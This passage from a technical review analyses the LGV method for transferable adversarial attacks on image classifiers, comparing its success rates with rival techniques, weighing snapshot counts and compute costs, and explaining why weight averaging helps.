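The main experiment compares LGV with four older techniques over three runs of 2,000 images each. The eight targets come from PyTorch's library of pretrained models. Like the surrogate, four are in the ResNet family: ResNet-50 itself, the deeper ResNet-152, and the variants ResNeXt-50 and WideResNet-50. The other four, DenseNet-201, VGG19, Inception v1 and Inception v3, have different designs.

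The four rival techniques need no extra training and only change how the attack computes its gradients:

- Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, with a factor of 0.9.
- Input diversity resizes the image at random, with probability 0.5 at each step and to no less than 90% of its size, before computing the gradient.
- Ghost Networks disturb the skip connections. A ResNet consists of blocks that compute x + F(x), where F is a small stack of layers called the residual module and the skip connection carries x around it. Ghost Networks replace this with λx + F(x) and draw λ afresh between 0.78 and 1.22.
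- The skip gradient method leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by 0.2 each time it passes back through a residual module. A path through three modules keeps only 0.8% of its weight, so the paths along the skip connections dominate.

The table below gives success rates under L∞, in per cent. The noise column is for the starting model with random-direction noise added to its weights and redrawn at each step. The rival column gives the best result from any tested rival or combination of rivals on the starting model.

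| Target | Starting model | With noise | Averaged model | Best rival | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.3 | 60.6 | 84.9 | 81.2 | 95.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6 | 40.5 | 63.9 | 66.9 | 85.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.8 | 39.9 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 83.7 |
| WideResNet-50 | 31.5 | 44.4 | 61.1 | 70.0 | 82.1 |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5 | 22.9 | 44.2 | 50.9 | 69.3 |
| VGG19 | 16.6 | 22.7 | 42.4 | 56.0 | 67.8 |
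| Inception v1 | 10.4 | 13.9 | 31.5 | 42.1 | 58.1 |
| Inception v3 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 12.2 | 23.6 | 25.3 |

The best competing method combines input diversity with momentum against ResNet-50, and adds the skip gradient method against the other seven targets. LGV beats it by 12 to 19 points on seven of the eight targets. The averaged model beats it only on ResNet-50, but is still a strong surrogate for a single network with an unmodified attack. It more than doubles the starting model's success rate against six targets and nearly doubles it against ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50.

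The exception is Inception v3, where LGV leads by less than two points. The standard deviations over the three runs are 1.9 for LGV and 1.6 for the rival, so this experiment doesn't establish which is better on that target. The number of attack steps may partly explain the small lead. Gubri and colleagues chose 50 because the starting model's success levels off there, but they report that LGV's success against both Inception networks is already falling by then, so a shorter attack would probably have widened the gap.

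"LGV: Boosting Adversarial Example Transferability from Large Geometric Vicinity" claims that LGV beats all combinations of the four techniques, but its tables include only nine of the 15 possible combinations (counting each technique alone). Ghost Networks are tested alone and with momentum, but not with input diversity or the skip gradient method. It would be surprising if one of the six missing combinations closed a gap of 15 points, but the gap against Inception v3 is smaller.

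The comparison also holds constant only the computation used for the attack itself. LGV needs the training data and ten more epochs of training, while the methods it is compared with need neither. For someone who trained the surrogate from scratch, the extra epochs add under 8% to the training computation. For someone who downloaded a ready-made ResNet-50, they are all of the training computation, whereas input diversity requires none. Later tests make a fairer comparison, with other methods that spend computation on the surrogate.

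The noise column is still useful. Its method changes the weights at every step, as LGV does, but without any training. It gains 15 points on ResNet-50 and barely more than one on Inception v3. Changing the network at every step therefore helps, but most of LGV's gain must come from which networks it uses.

LGV's lead is clearer under the L2 norm than under L∞. The L2 limit is ε = 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On a standard 224 × 224 colour image, this is about half the L2 length of the largest change the L∞ attack can make, though an L2 attack can concentrate its change on the pixels that matter most. On ResNet-50, LGV reaches 96.3%, against 53.9% for the starting model and 85.8% for the averaged model. On Inception v3, LGV reaches 42.8%, against 7.9% for the starting model, 15.8% for the averaged model and 25.8% for the best rival. LGV beats the best rival by 14 to 31 percentage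 points across all eight targets, so the near-tie on Inception v3 occurs only under L∞.

### What combines with LGV

The rival techniques act on the attack and LGV acts on the surrogate, so an attacker can use both. Sometimes this helps a great deal, and sometimes it makes LGV worse. These are the L∞ success rates for LGV plus each addition:

| Added to LGV | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG19 | Inception v1 | Inception v3 |
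|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.4 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 58.1 | 25.3 |
| Momentum | 97.1 | 73.2 | 71.6 | 60.7 | 27.4 |
| Input diversity | 93.8 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 71.5 | 38.9 |
| Input diversity and momentum | 96.9 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 45.4 |
| Ghost Networks | 94.2 | 66.9 | 66.6 | 56.2 | 24.4 |
| Skip gradient method | 86.9 | 60.6 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 31.7 |

Input diversity helps most against targets that differ most from the surrogate. Adding it to LGV changes the success rate by less than two points either way within the ResNet family, but raises it by over 13 points against both Inception networks. This pattern fits well with Gubri and colleagues' suggestion that different architectures learn some of the same invariances to changes in the image, and that input diversity captures these while LGV can't, because all its snapshots have the same architecture.

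Momentum adds a few points against every target. On Inception v1, input diversity alone adds 13.4 points and momentum alone adds 2.6, but using both adds 20.5, which is more than the sum of their separate gains. Averaged over the eight targets, LGV with both reaches about 82%, compared with 71% for LGV alone.

Momentum no longer helps under L2. It lowers LGV's success against all eight targets, for example from 71.8% to 62.7% on Inception v1, and it lowers the starting model's success too. Input diversity still helps, and adding it alone raises LGV's success to 82.2% on Inception v1 and 59.0% on Inception v3.

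Ghost Networks raise the starting model's success rate on ResNet-50 from 45.3% to 63.9%, but adding them to LGV slightly lowers LGV's success rate against every target under both norms. Under L∞, the drops are between one and three points. The smallest, on Inception v3, is within the variation between runs, but drops in all sixteen comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance, even if the comparisons are not independent.

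The skip gradient method reduces LGV's success the most. Under L∞, it lowers success by 8.5 points or more against DenseNet-201 and all four ResNets, but raises it against VGG19 and the two Inception networks. Under L2, it lowers success against all eight targets, so the harm is not limited to targets with shortcuts between their layers. Even under L∞, adding the skip gradient method to LGV with input diversity lowers success against every target.

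### Are the rivals poor stand-ins for weight sampling?

Gubri and colleagues interpret the failures of Ghost Networks and the skip gradient method as a sign that both techniques are poor approximations of LGV. On this view, disturbing the signals inside a network, or making its gradient flow more directly, takes little compute but samples nearby weights inaccurately. LGV samples them properly, so the two techniques add nothing to it.

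For Ghost Networks there is a good case for this, and one can make it stronger than they do. A block with a disturbed skip connection computes

λx + F(x) = λ · ( x + F(x)/λ )

Dividing the residual module's final weights by λ produces the bracket, and the layers that follow can absorb the factor λ into their own weights. A ghost network is therefore exactly equivalent to an ordinary ResNet with different weights. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, each with its own λ, so the technique samples weight space by randomly varying 16 values. It also performs much like adding random noise to all 25 million weights, as one would expect if ghost networks are a kind of random weight sampling. On the starting model, Ghost Networks beat that noise on every target, but never by more than 3.4 points under L∞, and both are far behind LGV.

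The results on combining Ghost Networks with LGV are weaker evidence. They could mean that the two techniques overlap, or that the range for λ was badly chosen. The appendix lists one range, 0.78 to 1.22, and no separate tuning for use with LGV. Snapshots from a high learning rate may tolerate either more or less disturbance than the starting model, and a disturbance of the wrong size could lower success even if the right size would raise it. On ResNet-50, success rates above 95% also leave very little room for improvement.

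This interpretation fits the skip gradient method much less well. The method changes only the backward computation, so it doesn't correspond to any shift in the weights. If it were merely a poor substitute for LGV, it would be hard to explain why adding it to LGV gains 6.4 points on Inception v3 under L∞ but loses 20 points on DenseNet-201 under L2.

Another explanation is that the method suppresses the variety among snapshots that LGV depends on. Most skip connections in a ResNet have no weights, so the snapshots differ mainly in their residual modules, whose gradients the method cuts to a fifth. Nobody has tested this in the LGV experiments. A simple test would be to raise the factor from 0.2 towards 1 and measure, at each value, LGV's success and how much the gradients of the forty snapshots differ. If this explanation is right, both should recover together.

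Gubri and colleagues also conclude that their results reduce the importance of two other suspected causes of poor transfer, the attack's optimisation method and a lack of input diversity. This conclusion is too strong for distant targets, where LGV leaves a good part of the input diversity problem unsolved. On Inception v1, adding input diversity raises LGV from 58.1% to 71.5%, and it raises the starting model without LGV from 10.4% to 27.7%.

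## How many snapshots are needed

About twenty snapshots do nearly as well as forty, judging by the curves that Gubri and colleagues publish in their appendix. But "how many snapshots" can refer to any of four settings, each with its own cost:

| Setting | Value in the LGV experiments | What a higher value costs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra epochs of training | 10 | Training time, once |
| Snapshots saved per epoch | 4 | Storage |
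| Snapshots used per attack step | 1 | Computation for every image |
| Attack steps | 50 | Computation for every image |

The collection here contains 40 snapshots, which is the number of epochs times the number of snapshots per epoch. The two attack settings determine how many of these can influence any one image. A cycling attack can't use more snapshots than it has steps, so with ten steps, a common choice in other papers, it uses only ten of the 40 for each image.

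An attack can also draw several snapshots at random at each step. If it draws m out of K, any given snapshot misses a step with probability 1 − m/K, so over T steps the attack uses on average

K · (1 − (1 − m/K)ᵀ)

different snapshots. Drawing four out of forty for ten steps gives about 26.

### Epochs and snapshots per epoch

Gubri and colleagues ran LGV for up to ten epochs and measured its success against all eight targets under both norms. Success levels off by ten epochs and is nearly as high after five for most targets. They also varied the number of snapshots saved per epoch, up to four. Saving two instead of four lowers success only slightly, and they suggest this for attackers who can store several networks but not forty.

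Stopping after five epochs instead of ten, or saving two snapshots per epoch instead of four, leaves twenty snapshots, assuming the runs of different lengths all saved four per epoch. The shorter run halves both training and storage, while saving less often halves only storage. The shorter run is therefore better if only training and storage matter.

A shorter run has fewer snapshots, and they come from earlier in the run, when the network is still recovering from the jump in learning rate. The curve for epochs therefore mixes the effects of snapshot number and timing. Saving forty snapshots within five epochs and comparing the result with the usual forty could separate the two. Gubri and colleagues never saved more than four per epoch, so they did not make this comparison.

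### What the snapshots cost

Ten extra epochs add 7.7% to the original 130, and five add 3.8%. Ten epochs on ImageNet require about 12.8 million passes through the network, each on one image. At the cycling attack's 50 passes per image, collecting the snapshots takes roughly as much computation as attacking 256,000 images. The full-ensemble attack, at 2,000 passes per image, reaches the same total after 6,400 images. (A training pass does somewhat more work than an attack pass, because it also computes gradients for the weights.)

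For someone attacking a few hundred images, then, training takes most of the compute, and using all forty snapshots at every step adds little. The snapshots add much more for someone who needs adversarial examples in bulk, for instance to train a more robust classifier. Wang and colleagues recommend that papers on transfer attacks report their computational overhead. For LGV, this means reporting the compute used for training and the compute used per image.

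Storage is a smaller problem. All forty snapshots would take up 4.1 GB, about an eighth of the 32 GB of memory on the graphics card Gubri and colleagues used. A cycling attack doesn't need them all in memory at once. If every image uses the snapshots in the same order, the attacker can load one snapshot, take one step on every image, and then load the next.

### Forty snapshots at every step

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, compared LGV with a rival method of their own and gave LGV all forty snapshots at every step. In a separate test of ways to save memory, they drew four of the forty at random for each step. Their surrogate was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and they ran ten steps of I-FGSM with ε = 16/255. These are LGV's success rates in per cent:

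| Target | All 40 per step | 4 per step |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| WideResNet-101 | 92.8 | 86.9 |
| BiT-101 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Inception-v4 | 83.4 | 73.8 |
| **Mean of convolutional targets** | 85.2 | 76.7 |
| ViT-Base | 21.7 | 16.1 |
| DeiT-Base | 33.6 | 28.1 |
| Swin-Base | 25.7 | 18.4 |
| PiT-Base | 35.3 | 26.9 |
| **Mean of vision transformers** | 29.1 | 22.4 |

The success rate falls by 5.5 to 9.6 points on every target. This removes nearly a quarter of the successes on vision transformers, because the rates there are low to begin with, but only a tenth of those on convolutional networks. In exchange, the attack needs 40 backward passes per image instead of 400.

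Another figure in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this table. To justify using all forty snapshots at each step, Li and colleagues state that this raised LGV's average success on ImageNet by 3.3% (presumably percentage points) over its original version, which uses one snapshot per step. But in the table, going from forty snapshots per step to four lowers average success over the eight targets by 7.6 points, more than twice the apparent drop from going to one. One would expect going to one to cause the larger drop, since the original version uses at most ten different snapshots in ten steps, while four random draws per step use about 26. Li and colleagues give no results for individual targets with one snapshot per step, and they don't comment on the discrepancy. Until someone repeats the comparison, it is unclear how much using fewer snapshots per step reduces an attacker's success.

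### Why each further snapshot adds less

Each snapshot starts from the one before it, only a quarter of an epoch earlier, so neighbouring snapshots probably make similar errors. Suppose each snapshot's gradient consists of a direction that works on the target plus an error, and that the errors of neighbours have correlation r, those two places apart r², those three places apart r³, and so on. Averaging K such errors then reduces them about as much as averaging

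K · (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. Take r = 0.5 as an example. Forty snapshots are then worth about 13 independent ones. If the attacker saves only every second snapshot over the same ten epochs, the correlation between neighbours falls to 0.25, and the twenty that remain are worth 12. If the attacker stops after five epochs instead, the twenty snapshots still have a correlation of 0.5 and are worth fewer than 7.

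Gubri and colleagues don't report this correlation, so the value of 0.5 is made up, but some correlation of this kind would explain why two snapshots per epoch do almost as well as four. It would also favor the longer run if training compute is plentiful but storage is limited. For the same reason, a ten-step cycling attack should work better with ten snapshots drawn from all ten epochs than with ten consecutive ones, so collecting forty has some value even if the attack uses only ten of them on each image.

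The snapshots share some errors because they have the same architecture and starting model, and averaging doesn't remove these. These shared errors probably matter most for targets with a different architecture, such as Inception v3, where LGV's success rate levels off at about 25% under L∞. On the ResNet-50 target, LGV already succeeds 95% of the time, so its curve has to flatten.

Adding networks can even lower the attack's success rate. Li and colleagues added checkpoints from ordinary training to the surrogate, from least to most overfitted. The success rate rose at first but fell when they added the most overfitted ones.

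### What theory predicts

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, derive a limit on how far an ensemble attack can fall short. They imagine a distribution of networks from which both the surrogates and the target come. For a given ε, some altered image has the highest average loss over that distribution. The transferability error of any other altered image is the amount by which its average loss falls below this maximum. For an image crafted on N surrogates, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

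error ≤ 4R + √( (18γβ²/N) · ln( 2^(2+1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ ) )

Here β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1). R measures how flexible the ensemble's losses are, and for simple networks it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. H measures how much the surrogates' weights depend on each other. It equals 1 if they are independent and grows with dependence, which weakens the guarantee.

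For a chain of snapshots, the guarantee may stop improving as N grows. If each snapshot depends on the previous one to the same degree, H grows roughly exponentially with N, so its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to N and cancels the division by N. More snapshots can still help, because the formula is only an upper limit on the error, and averaging over a chain helps as long as distant snapshots are nearly independent. But the theory doesn't guarantee steady improvement with N for LGV without further assumptions.

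Yao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as they increased the ensemble to 18 networks. The networks were small and trained separately on small images, and the target was a ResNet-18, so these experiments test the benefit of adding networks under easier conditions than LGV's.

### Larger sets of separately trained networks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 surrogates, drawn from public image classifiers with many different architectures. Their attack was targeted, meaning that the target had to give one particular wrong answer, such as "cat". With ε = 8/255 and 40 steps, the success rate followed

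success rate = a · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, and a and C are constants fitted to each case. Every doubling of T therefore adds the same number of points, and going from 20 networks to 40 gains as much as going from one to two. The rule has to fail near 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to reduce ε to 2/255 to see it at all, because with a larger ε success soon reached the ceiling.

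They also prove that for independent surrogates, the gap between the loss reached and the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T. They note that their own networks aren't strictly independent, because most were trained on ImageNet. LGV's snapshots are much further from being independent.

LGV seems to level off faster than the logarithmic rule predicts. Against DenseNet-201 under L∞, the success rate is 17.5% with the starting model and 69.3% with forty snapshots. A single snapshot is usually no better than the starting model, so going from one snapshot to forty, or 5.3 doublings, adds about 52 points. Under the rule, the last doubling, from 20 to 40, would add nearly ten points. Gubri and colleagues describe the loss from stopping at 20 as minor, which they probably would not have said of ten points. A success rate of 69% is still well below the maximum, so correlation between snapshots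 is a more likely explanation for the leveling off than a ceiling effect.

Large ensembles also have a problem that Liu and colleagues call gradient conflict. The gradients of separately trained networks point in nearly random directions, so they largely cancel out when averaged. If the gradients are completely unrelated and equal in length, the mean of 30 is only about 18% as long as one of them. Liu and colleagues found that a plain momentum attack still succeeded more often as networks were added, but fell behind attacks designed to reduce the conflict. Snapshots from a single run probably conflict less, though nobody in these studies measured it.

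The closest parallel to LGV's choice between cycling and the full ensemble comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*. They separate the number of networks used at each step, which determines the cost, from the number of different networks used over the whole attack. Their collection had 20 pre-trained networks, and their attack took ten steps with momentum at ε = 16/255. The success rates are averages over eight targets, four of them with defences:

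| Networks at each step | Different networks over ten steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 | 4 | 72.6% |
| 4, drawn afresh | about 18 on average | 88.4% |
| All 20 | 20 | 93.2% |

Changing the four networks at every step closes about three quarters of the gap between using four fixed networks and using all 20, with a fifth of the compute that all 20 require. In a smaller test against four defended targets, attacks using three fixed networks succeeded 30.8% of the time. Adding a fourth network to the pool while still using three per step raised this to 35.1%, almost the entire gain from using all four at every step (35.2%).

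How the attack picks networks also matters a little. When Yang and colleagues used two networks per step, the success rate was 83.5% if the attack could pick the same network again in a later step, and 85.5% if it had to go through the whole pool first. LGV's attack already cycles through the whole pool before repeating a network. Yang and colleagues also enlarged the pool from 4 to 40 networks, using four per step, and the gains slowed after about 20.

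These results favour cycling, but it would probably perform less well in an attack without momentum. Yang and colleagues used a momentum factor of 1, so earlier gradients keep their full weight and every step draws on all the networks used so far. The standard LGV attack has no momentum, and each step uses the gradient from a single snapshot.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) also finds that more surrogates help, though it attacks large models that take both images and text. Its success rate fell to 60.0% when the attack used one surrogate instead of three. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) has a result more relevant to snapshots. One of the attacks it tests uses a fixed total of 28 checkpoints from several architectures, and that attack's success rose as the total was spread over six and then eight architectures.

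That suggests adding a second architecture rather than more snapshots of the first, but doing so did not improve transfer in the one test with LGV. When Li and colleagues combined snapshots of a ResNet-18 with those of a small vision transformer, the success rate on convolutional targets fell from 85.2% to 71.8%, and the rate on vision transformers stayed at about 29%.

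## Why the averaged model can beat every snapshot

LGV's snapshots make poor surrogates individually. Gubri and colleagues attacked each of the forty snapshots alone and tested the resulting adversarial examples on all eight targets. No snapshot was consistently better than the starting model, and the starting model was usually better, even though the loss is flatter around the snapshots. But averaging the weights of the same forty snapshots gives a model whose adversarial examples fool the ResNet-50 target 84.9% of the time under L∞, compared with 45.3% for the starting model.

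The mean is made entirely from the snapshots, so averaging probably removes something that makes each of them a bad surrogate. The most obvious candidate is the noise that a high learning rate leaves in the weights. Removing it would explain why the mean beats the individual snapshots, but not why it beats the starting model, which has very little such noise, or why attacking the snapshots in turn works even better than attacking the mean.

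### Noise around a minimum

The one-weight example of constant-rate sampling gives an idea of how much noise averaging can remove. Its loss is L = ½hw², where h is the curvature, and SGD at a constant rate η with gradient noise of variance s² leaves the weight scattered around the minimum with variance

V = ηs² / ( h(2 − ηh) )

With h = 10, η = 0.05 and s = 1, V is 0.0033, so a snapshot typically lies about 0.06 from the minimum. Its loss exceeds the lowest possible value by ½hV on average, or about 0.0167. The mean of 40 independent snapshots has a fortieth of the variance, so its excess loss is about 0.0004. Getting a single snapshot that good would require cutting the learning rate thirtyfold, from 0.05 to about 0.0017.

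With only one weight, though, the averaged model would not usually beat every snapshot. Among forty independent snapshots, the one that happened to land nearest the minimum would typically be about 0.002 away from it, while the mean of all forty would be about 0.009 away.

With 100 directions like this one and independent noise in each, the excess losses add up to an average of about 1.67 per snapshot, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. The best of forty snapshots would still have an excess loss of about 1.2, because a snapshot that happens to be close to the minimum in some directions is far from it in others. Averaging the weights of all forty would reduce the excess loss to about 0.04.

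### The edge of a good region

Izmailov and colleagues, who introduced stochastic weight averaging in 2018, found this pattern in real networks. SGD with a constant or cyclical learning rate moved around the edge of a region of good networks without reaching its middle. The mean of the weights it visited lay inside the region and classified new images better.

SGD keeps missing the middle because, in a space with millions of dimensions, almost all the random points around a centre are about equally far from it. In a simple example from the LGV experiments, Gubri and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each of a ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights, and note that the noisy copies lie close to a sphere around the original. The sphere's radius is about 25, and the distance varies by less than 0.01 from one copy to the next, so no copy lands near the original by chance.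 The mean of forty copies would be only about 4 away from it.

SGD noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so the snapshots lie roughly on a stretched sphere, but the same reasoning applies as long as many directions contribute.

Averaging also requires the snapshots to share a valley in the loss. If they were split between two valleys, the mean could end up on the ridge between them and perform worse than every snapshot. LGV's high learning rate makes this a real risk because it is meant to push the weights away from where they started. The accuracy figures suggest that the snapshots ended up in one broad valley. The averaged model classifies 72.17% of test images correctly, compared with 70.83% for all forty snapshots voting together, and a network on a ridge would be very unlikely to outperform that vote.

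### Snapshots that resemble their neighbours

The calculation above treats the snapshots as independent, but each one comes from training the previous one further. In the one-weight example, each update multiplies the old weight by 1 − ηh and adds fresh noise, so the correlation between the weight now and the weight k updates later is (1 − ηh)ᵏ. For h = 10 and η = 0.05, the correlation halves with every update. LGV's snapshots are 1,251 updates apart, so they are practically independent in a direction this steep.

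A flat direction behaves differently. With h = 0.001, the correlation between neighbouring snapshots is still 0.94, and averaging all forty only halves the variance. (These figures are for SGD without momentum. Momentum of 0.9 makes such slow movement about ten times faster, so the same correlation would occur at a curvature of 0.0001, which isn't far from the average curvature around a snapshot.)

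The weights may also still be moving along a flat direction when the collection ends. Suppose the starting model is at distance 1 from the minimum in the direction with h = 0.001. Ignoring the noise, the last of the forty snapshots is at distance 0.08. Their mean is at 0.36 because it includes all the earlier snapshots, so averaging moves the network back, away from the minimum.

The setback in one flat direction raises the loss by only about 0.00006, while averaging lowers it by about 0.016 in the steep direction with h = 10. It would take around 270 such flat directions to cancel the gain from one steep direction. But a real network has far more flat directions than steep ones, so these small increases could add up.

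People who average weights for accuracy therefore limit how far back the average reaches. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested averaging on seven large training tasks, from machine translation to image classification, and got the best results with a window of about 1% of the training run. For a ResNet-50 with 130 epochs of regular training and ten more for LGV, this would be about the last six snapshots. LGV averages all forty, including those from its first epochs. The LGV paper doesn't include a test of an average without the early snapshots, which would be easy to run and possibly worthwhile.

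### Averaging instead of lowering the learning rate

Normal training removes the noise by lowering the learning rate, so averaging weights collected at a high learning rate should work as a substitute. According to Ajroldi and colleagues, Sandler and colleagues proved in 2023 that the two methods are equivalent for SGD.

*Through the River* (2025), a paper on training language models, describes the loss landscape as a river valley. The loss falls gently along the river and rises steeply up the hills on either side. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly downstream but makes them bounce between the hillsides. Averaging the weights cancels the bouncing, so the mean stays close to the river. The paper reports that a constant learning rate with averaging matches a decaying schedule at any point during training.

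Ajroldi and colleagues are less optimistic, because the averaging methods they tried could not fully replace a learning-rate schedule. On all seven tasks, the averaged checkpoints performed much like a run whose learning rate fell faster. Averaging reached the benchmark's target scores in 78% of the usual number of steps, and its advantage shrank towards the end of training, when the schedule had already lowered the rate. These results fit the idea that averaging and lowering the rate have the same effect. Their main optimiser was a relative of Adam rather than plain SGD, so the equivalence proved for SGD may not hold exactly.

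The LGV figures fit this second view better. The averaged model is four percentage points less accurate than the starting model and has a higher test loss, but the two should classify about equally well if averaging removed all the damage of a high learning rate. Averaging forty snapshots should remove nearly all the noise in steep directions, so the remaining loss probably comes from flat directions, or from a valley floor that is higher than the place where regular training ended.

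That higher loss also means the noise argument can't fully explain why the averaged model succeeds as a surrogate. The argument is about loss on ordinary images, and the starting model has a lower loss on those than the averaged model does.

### Cutting the rate and watching transfer

If noise makes networks trained at a high learning rate bad surrogates, lowering the rate should improve their transfer almost immediately. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) tested this by training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and attacking it at every epoch. The learning rate started at 0.1 and was divided by ten after epochs 50 and 100. The success rate jumped after each cut, and the best surrogate for each of the ten targets came from epochs 51 to 55.

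Gubri and colleagues trained five more networks to check whether networks simply make the best surrogates a third of the way through training. Each had a single learning-rate cut, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. The peak in success rate moved with the cut every time, though it was smaller with the cut at epoch 25, when the network was still in its early phase of learning. Without a cut, the success rate levelled off and never peaked. The networks trained at a constant rate resemble LGV's snapshots in that each still has all its noise.

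The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and its trace both dropped abruptly at each cut, so the loss became flatter as transfer improved. But the cut also removes noise, so this experiment can't show whether the flatness or the reduced noise helps the attack.

*Going Further* also tests directly whether the weights bounce across the valley. For every fourth SGD update in the five epochs before and after a learning-rate cut, Gubri and colleagues fitted a parabola to the loss along the step and checked whether the update went past the lowest point. The updates overshot more before the cut than after it (p below 10⁻¹⁵ for the first cut and 0.004 for the second). The tests treat updates from the same training run as independent, which makes the p-values too small, but the direction of the difference fits the river-valley picture.

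The one-weight example also gives the right speed for the drop in loss after the learning rate is cut. If the rate falls from 0.05 to 0.005 in a direction with h = 10, the excess loss falls from 0.0167 to 0.0013, mostly within a few dozen updates. An epoch of CIFAR-10 has about 390 updates, so most of the excess loss should be gone by the first measurement after the cut.

As training continued at the lower rate, sharpness slowly rose again and transfer fell, leaving the fully trained network a much worse surrogate than the one from just after the cut. Gubri and colleagues describe SGD as falling into deep, sharp holes whose features are too specific to the surrogate. The learning rate's limit on curvature may explain why this happens only after a cut. Plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.1 can't settle anywhere with a curvature above 20, but at 0.01 the limit is 200, so the weights can settle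 in sharper regions than the higher rate allowed.

Averaging may have an advantage over cutting the learning rate. Both remove noise, but with averaging, SGD continues at the high rate while the snapshots are collected, so the weights never settle into a sharp minimum.

### Averages from low and high learning rates

A network near the end of an ordinary schedule has little noise left, so averaging its late weights shouldn't help much. In *Going Further*, Gubri and colleagues averaged the weights from the last quarter of regular training, when the learning rate had fallen to 0.001. They also took the best network from the middle of training, which they chose on separate images and targets, and on ImageNet they tested LGV's averaged model as well. These are the average success rates over ten targets with ε = 4/255:

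| Single surrogate | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| Best epoch of regular training | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| Average of late weights | 20.8% | 60.3% |
| LGV's averaged model | 38.7% | not tested |

(The ImageNet averages are lower than LGV's usual results because two of the ten targets are vision transformers, which these attacks rarely fool.)

Averaging late weights gains 3 points on ImageNet, while averaging LGV's snapshots gains 21. Since the operation is the same, the difference must come from the weights being averaged. This supports the argument that averaging helps in proportion to the noise it removes.

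The best epoch of regular training suggests that averaging weights and cutting the learning rate are not interchangeable for transfer. On ImageNet this was epoch 66, six epochs after the second cut. Like LGV's averaged model, that network had trained at a high rate and then lost most of its noise, but its attack success rate was only 20.0%, about half that of the averaged model.

One possible reason is that the learning-rate cuts came too early or the measurements too late. By the end of the first epoch after a cut, an ImageNet network has already made about 5,000 updates at the lower rate and may have started to settle into a sharper region. CIFAR-10 epochs are more than ten times shorter, which might be why the best epoch gains 14 points there and only two on ImageNet. Alternatively, LGV's high rate may move an already converged network into a region that regular training doesn't reach.

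An experiment requiring fairly little compute could separate these explanations. It would run LGV's ten epochs as usual, lower the learning rate to 0.005 for a few hundred updates, and then attack the resulting single network. If the resulting adversarial examples transferred about as well as the averaged model's, removing noise would be all that averaging does. If they transferred much less well, the mean would have a further advantage, perhaps from its position in the flat directions. None of the LGV experiments includes this comparison.

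Gubri's thesis gives further evidence that the high learning rate matters for where the weights go. He compared LGV's snapshots with networks he had collected for SWAG at a learning rate of 0.001, running the attack on each set without averaging the weights. Under L∞, adversarial examples from the low-rate networks fooled the ResNet-50 target 63.8% of the time, compared with 94.7% for those from LGV's snapshots. On Inception v3, the success rates were 6.5% and 26.2%.

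The low-rate networks did almost as well as copies of the starting model with random-direction noise, which reached 60.6% on ResNet-50 and 6.6% on Inception v3 in the main LGV experiment. On the other six targets the two also differ by less than two points. The match is only approximate because the runs were separate, but it suggests that ten epochs at a low rate achieve little more than adding random noise to the weights. An attacker accepts the noise in LGV's snapshots to reach a better region, and averaging can then remove it.

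### Averaging weights and averaging gradients

Attacking the averaged model also approximates attacking all forty snapshots together. Gubri and colleagues show that the model's gradient is approximately the mean of the snapshots' gradients, extending an argument about predictions from the original work on stochastic weight averaging.

Write g(w) for ∇ₓL(x; y, w), the gradient with respect to the pixels when the network has weights w. Near the mean weights w̄, each snapshot's gradient is

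g(wₖ) ≈ g(w̄) + J·(wₖ − w̄)

where the matrix J contains the rate at which each pixel's gradient changes as each weight changes. Now average over the K snapshots:

(1/K) · Σₖ g(wₖ) ≈ g(w̄) + J · (1/K) · Σₖ (wₖ − w̄)

The differences from a mean sum to zero, so the last term vanishes for any J. This leaves g(w̄), the gradient of the averaged model.

The approximation leaves out terms that depend on the square of the distance between the snapshots and their mean. Suppose a pixel's gradient depends on one weight as g(w) = w² − 4.5, and two snapshots have w = 1 and w = 3. Their gradients are −3.5 and 4.5, with a mean of +0.5. The averaged model has w = 2 and a gradient of −0.5. I-FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so an attack using the mean gradient and an attack on the averaged model would move this pixel in opposite directions. If the snapshots were at 1.9 and 2.1 instead, the mean gradient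 would be −0.49 and the averaged model's −0.50, so both attacks would move the pixel in the same direction.

The approximation is accurate only if the snapshots are close together, which Gubri and colleagues assume. This assumption fits poorly with the rest of the method, since LGV uses a learning rate chosen to spread them out. The derivation also assumes that the loss is smooth in both pixels and weights. A ResNet sets negative internal signals to zero, which puts a kink in its loss wherever a signal changes sign, and a large move in weight space crosses many of these kinks.

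The decomposition still helps explain why a single snapshot does badly. Its gradient is the sum of a part that all the snapshots share, g(w̄), and its own deviation. Suppose, for illustration, that the shared part has length 1 and points in a direction that works on the target, while the deviation has length 2 and is perpendicular to it. The cosine of the angle between the snapshot's gradient and the useful direction is then 0.45. If the deviations of forty snapshots are independent, their mean has length 0.32, and the cosine for the averaged gradient rises to 0.95. By the formula of Demontis and colleagues, the same ε would then raise the target's loss about twice as much as with a single snapshot.

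### Where the averaged model falls short

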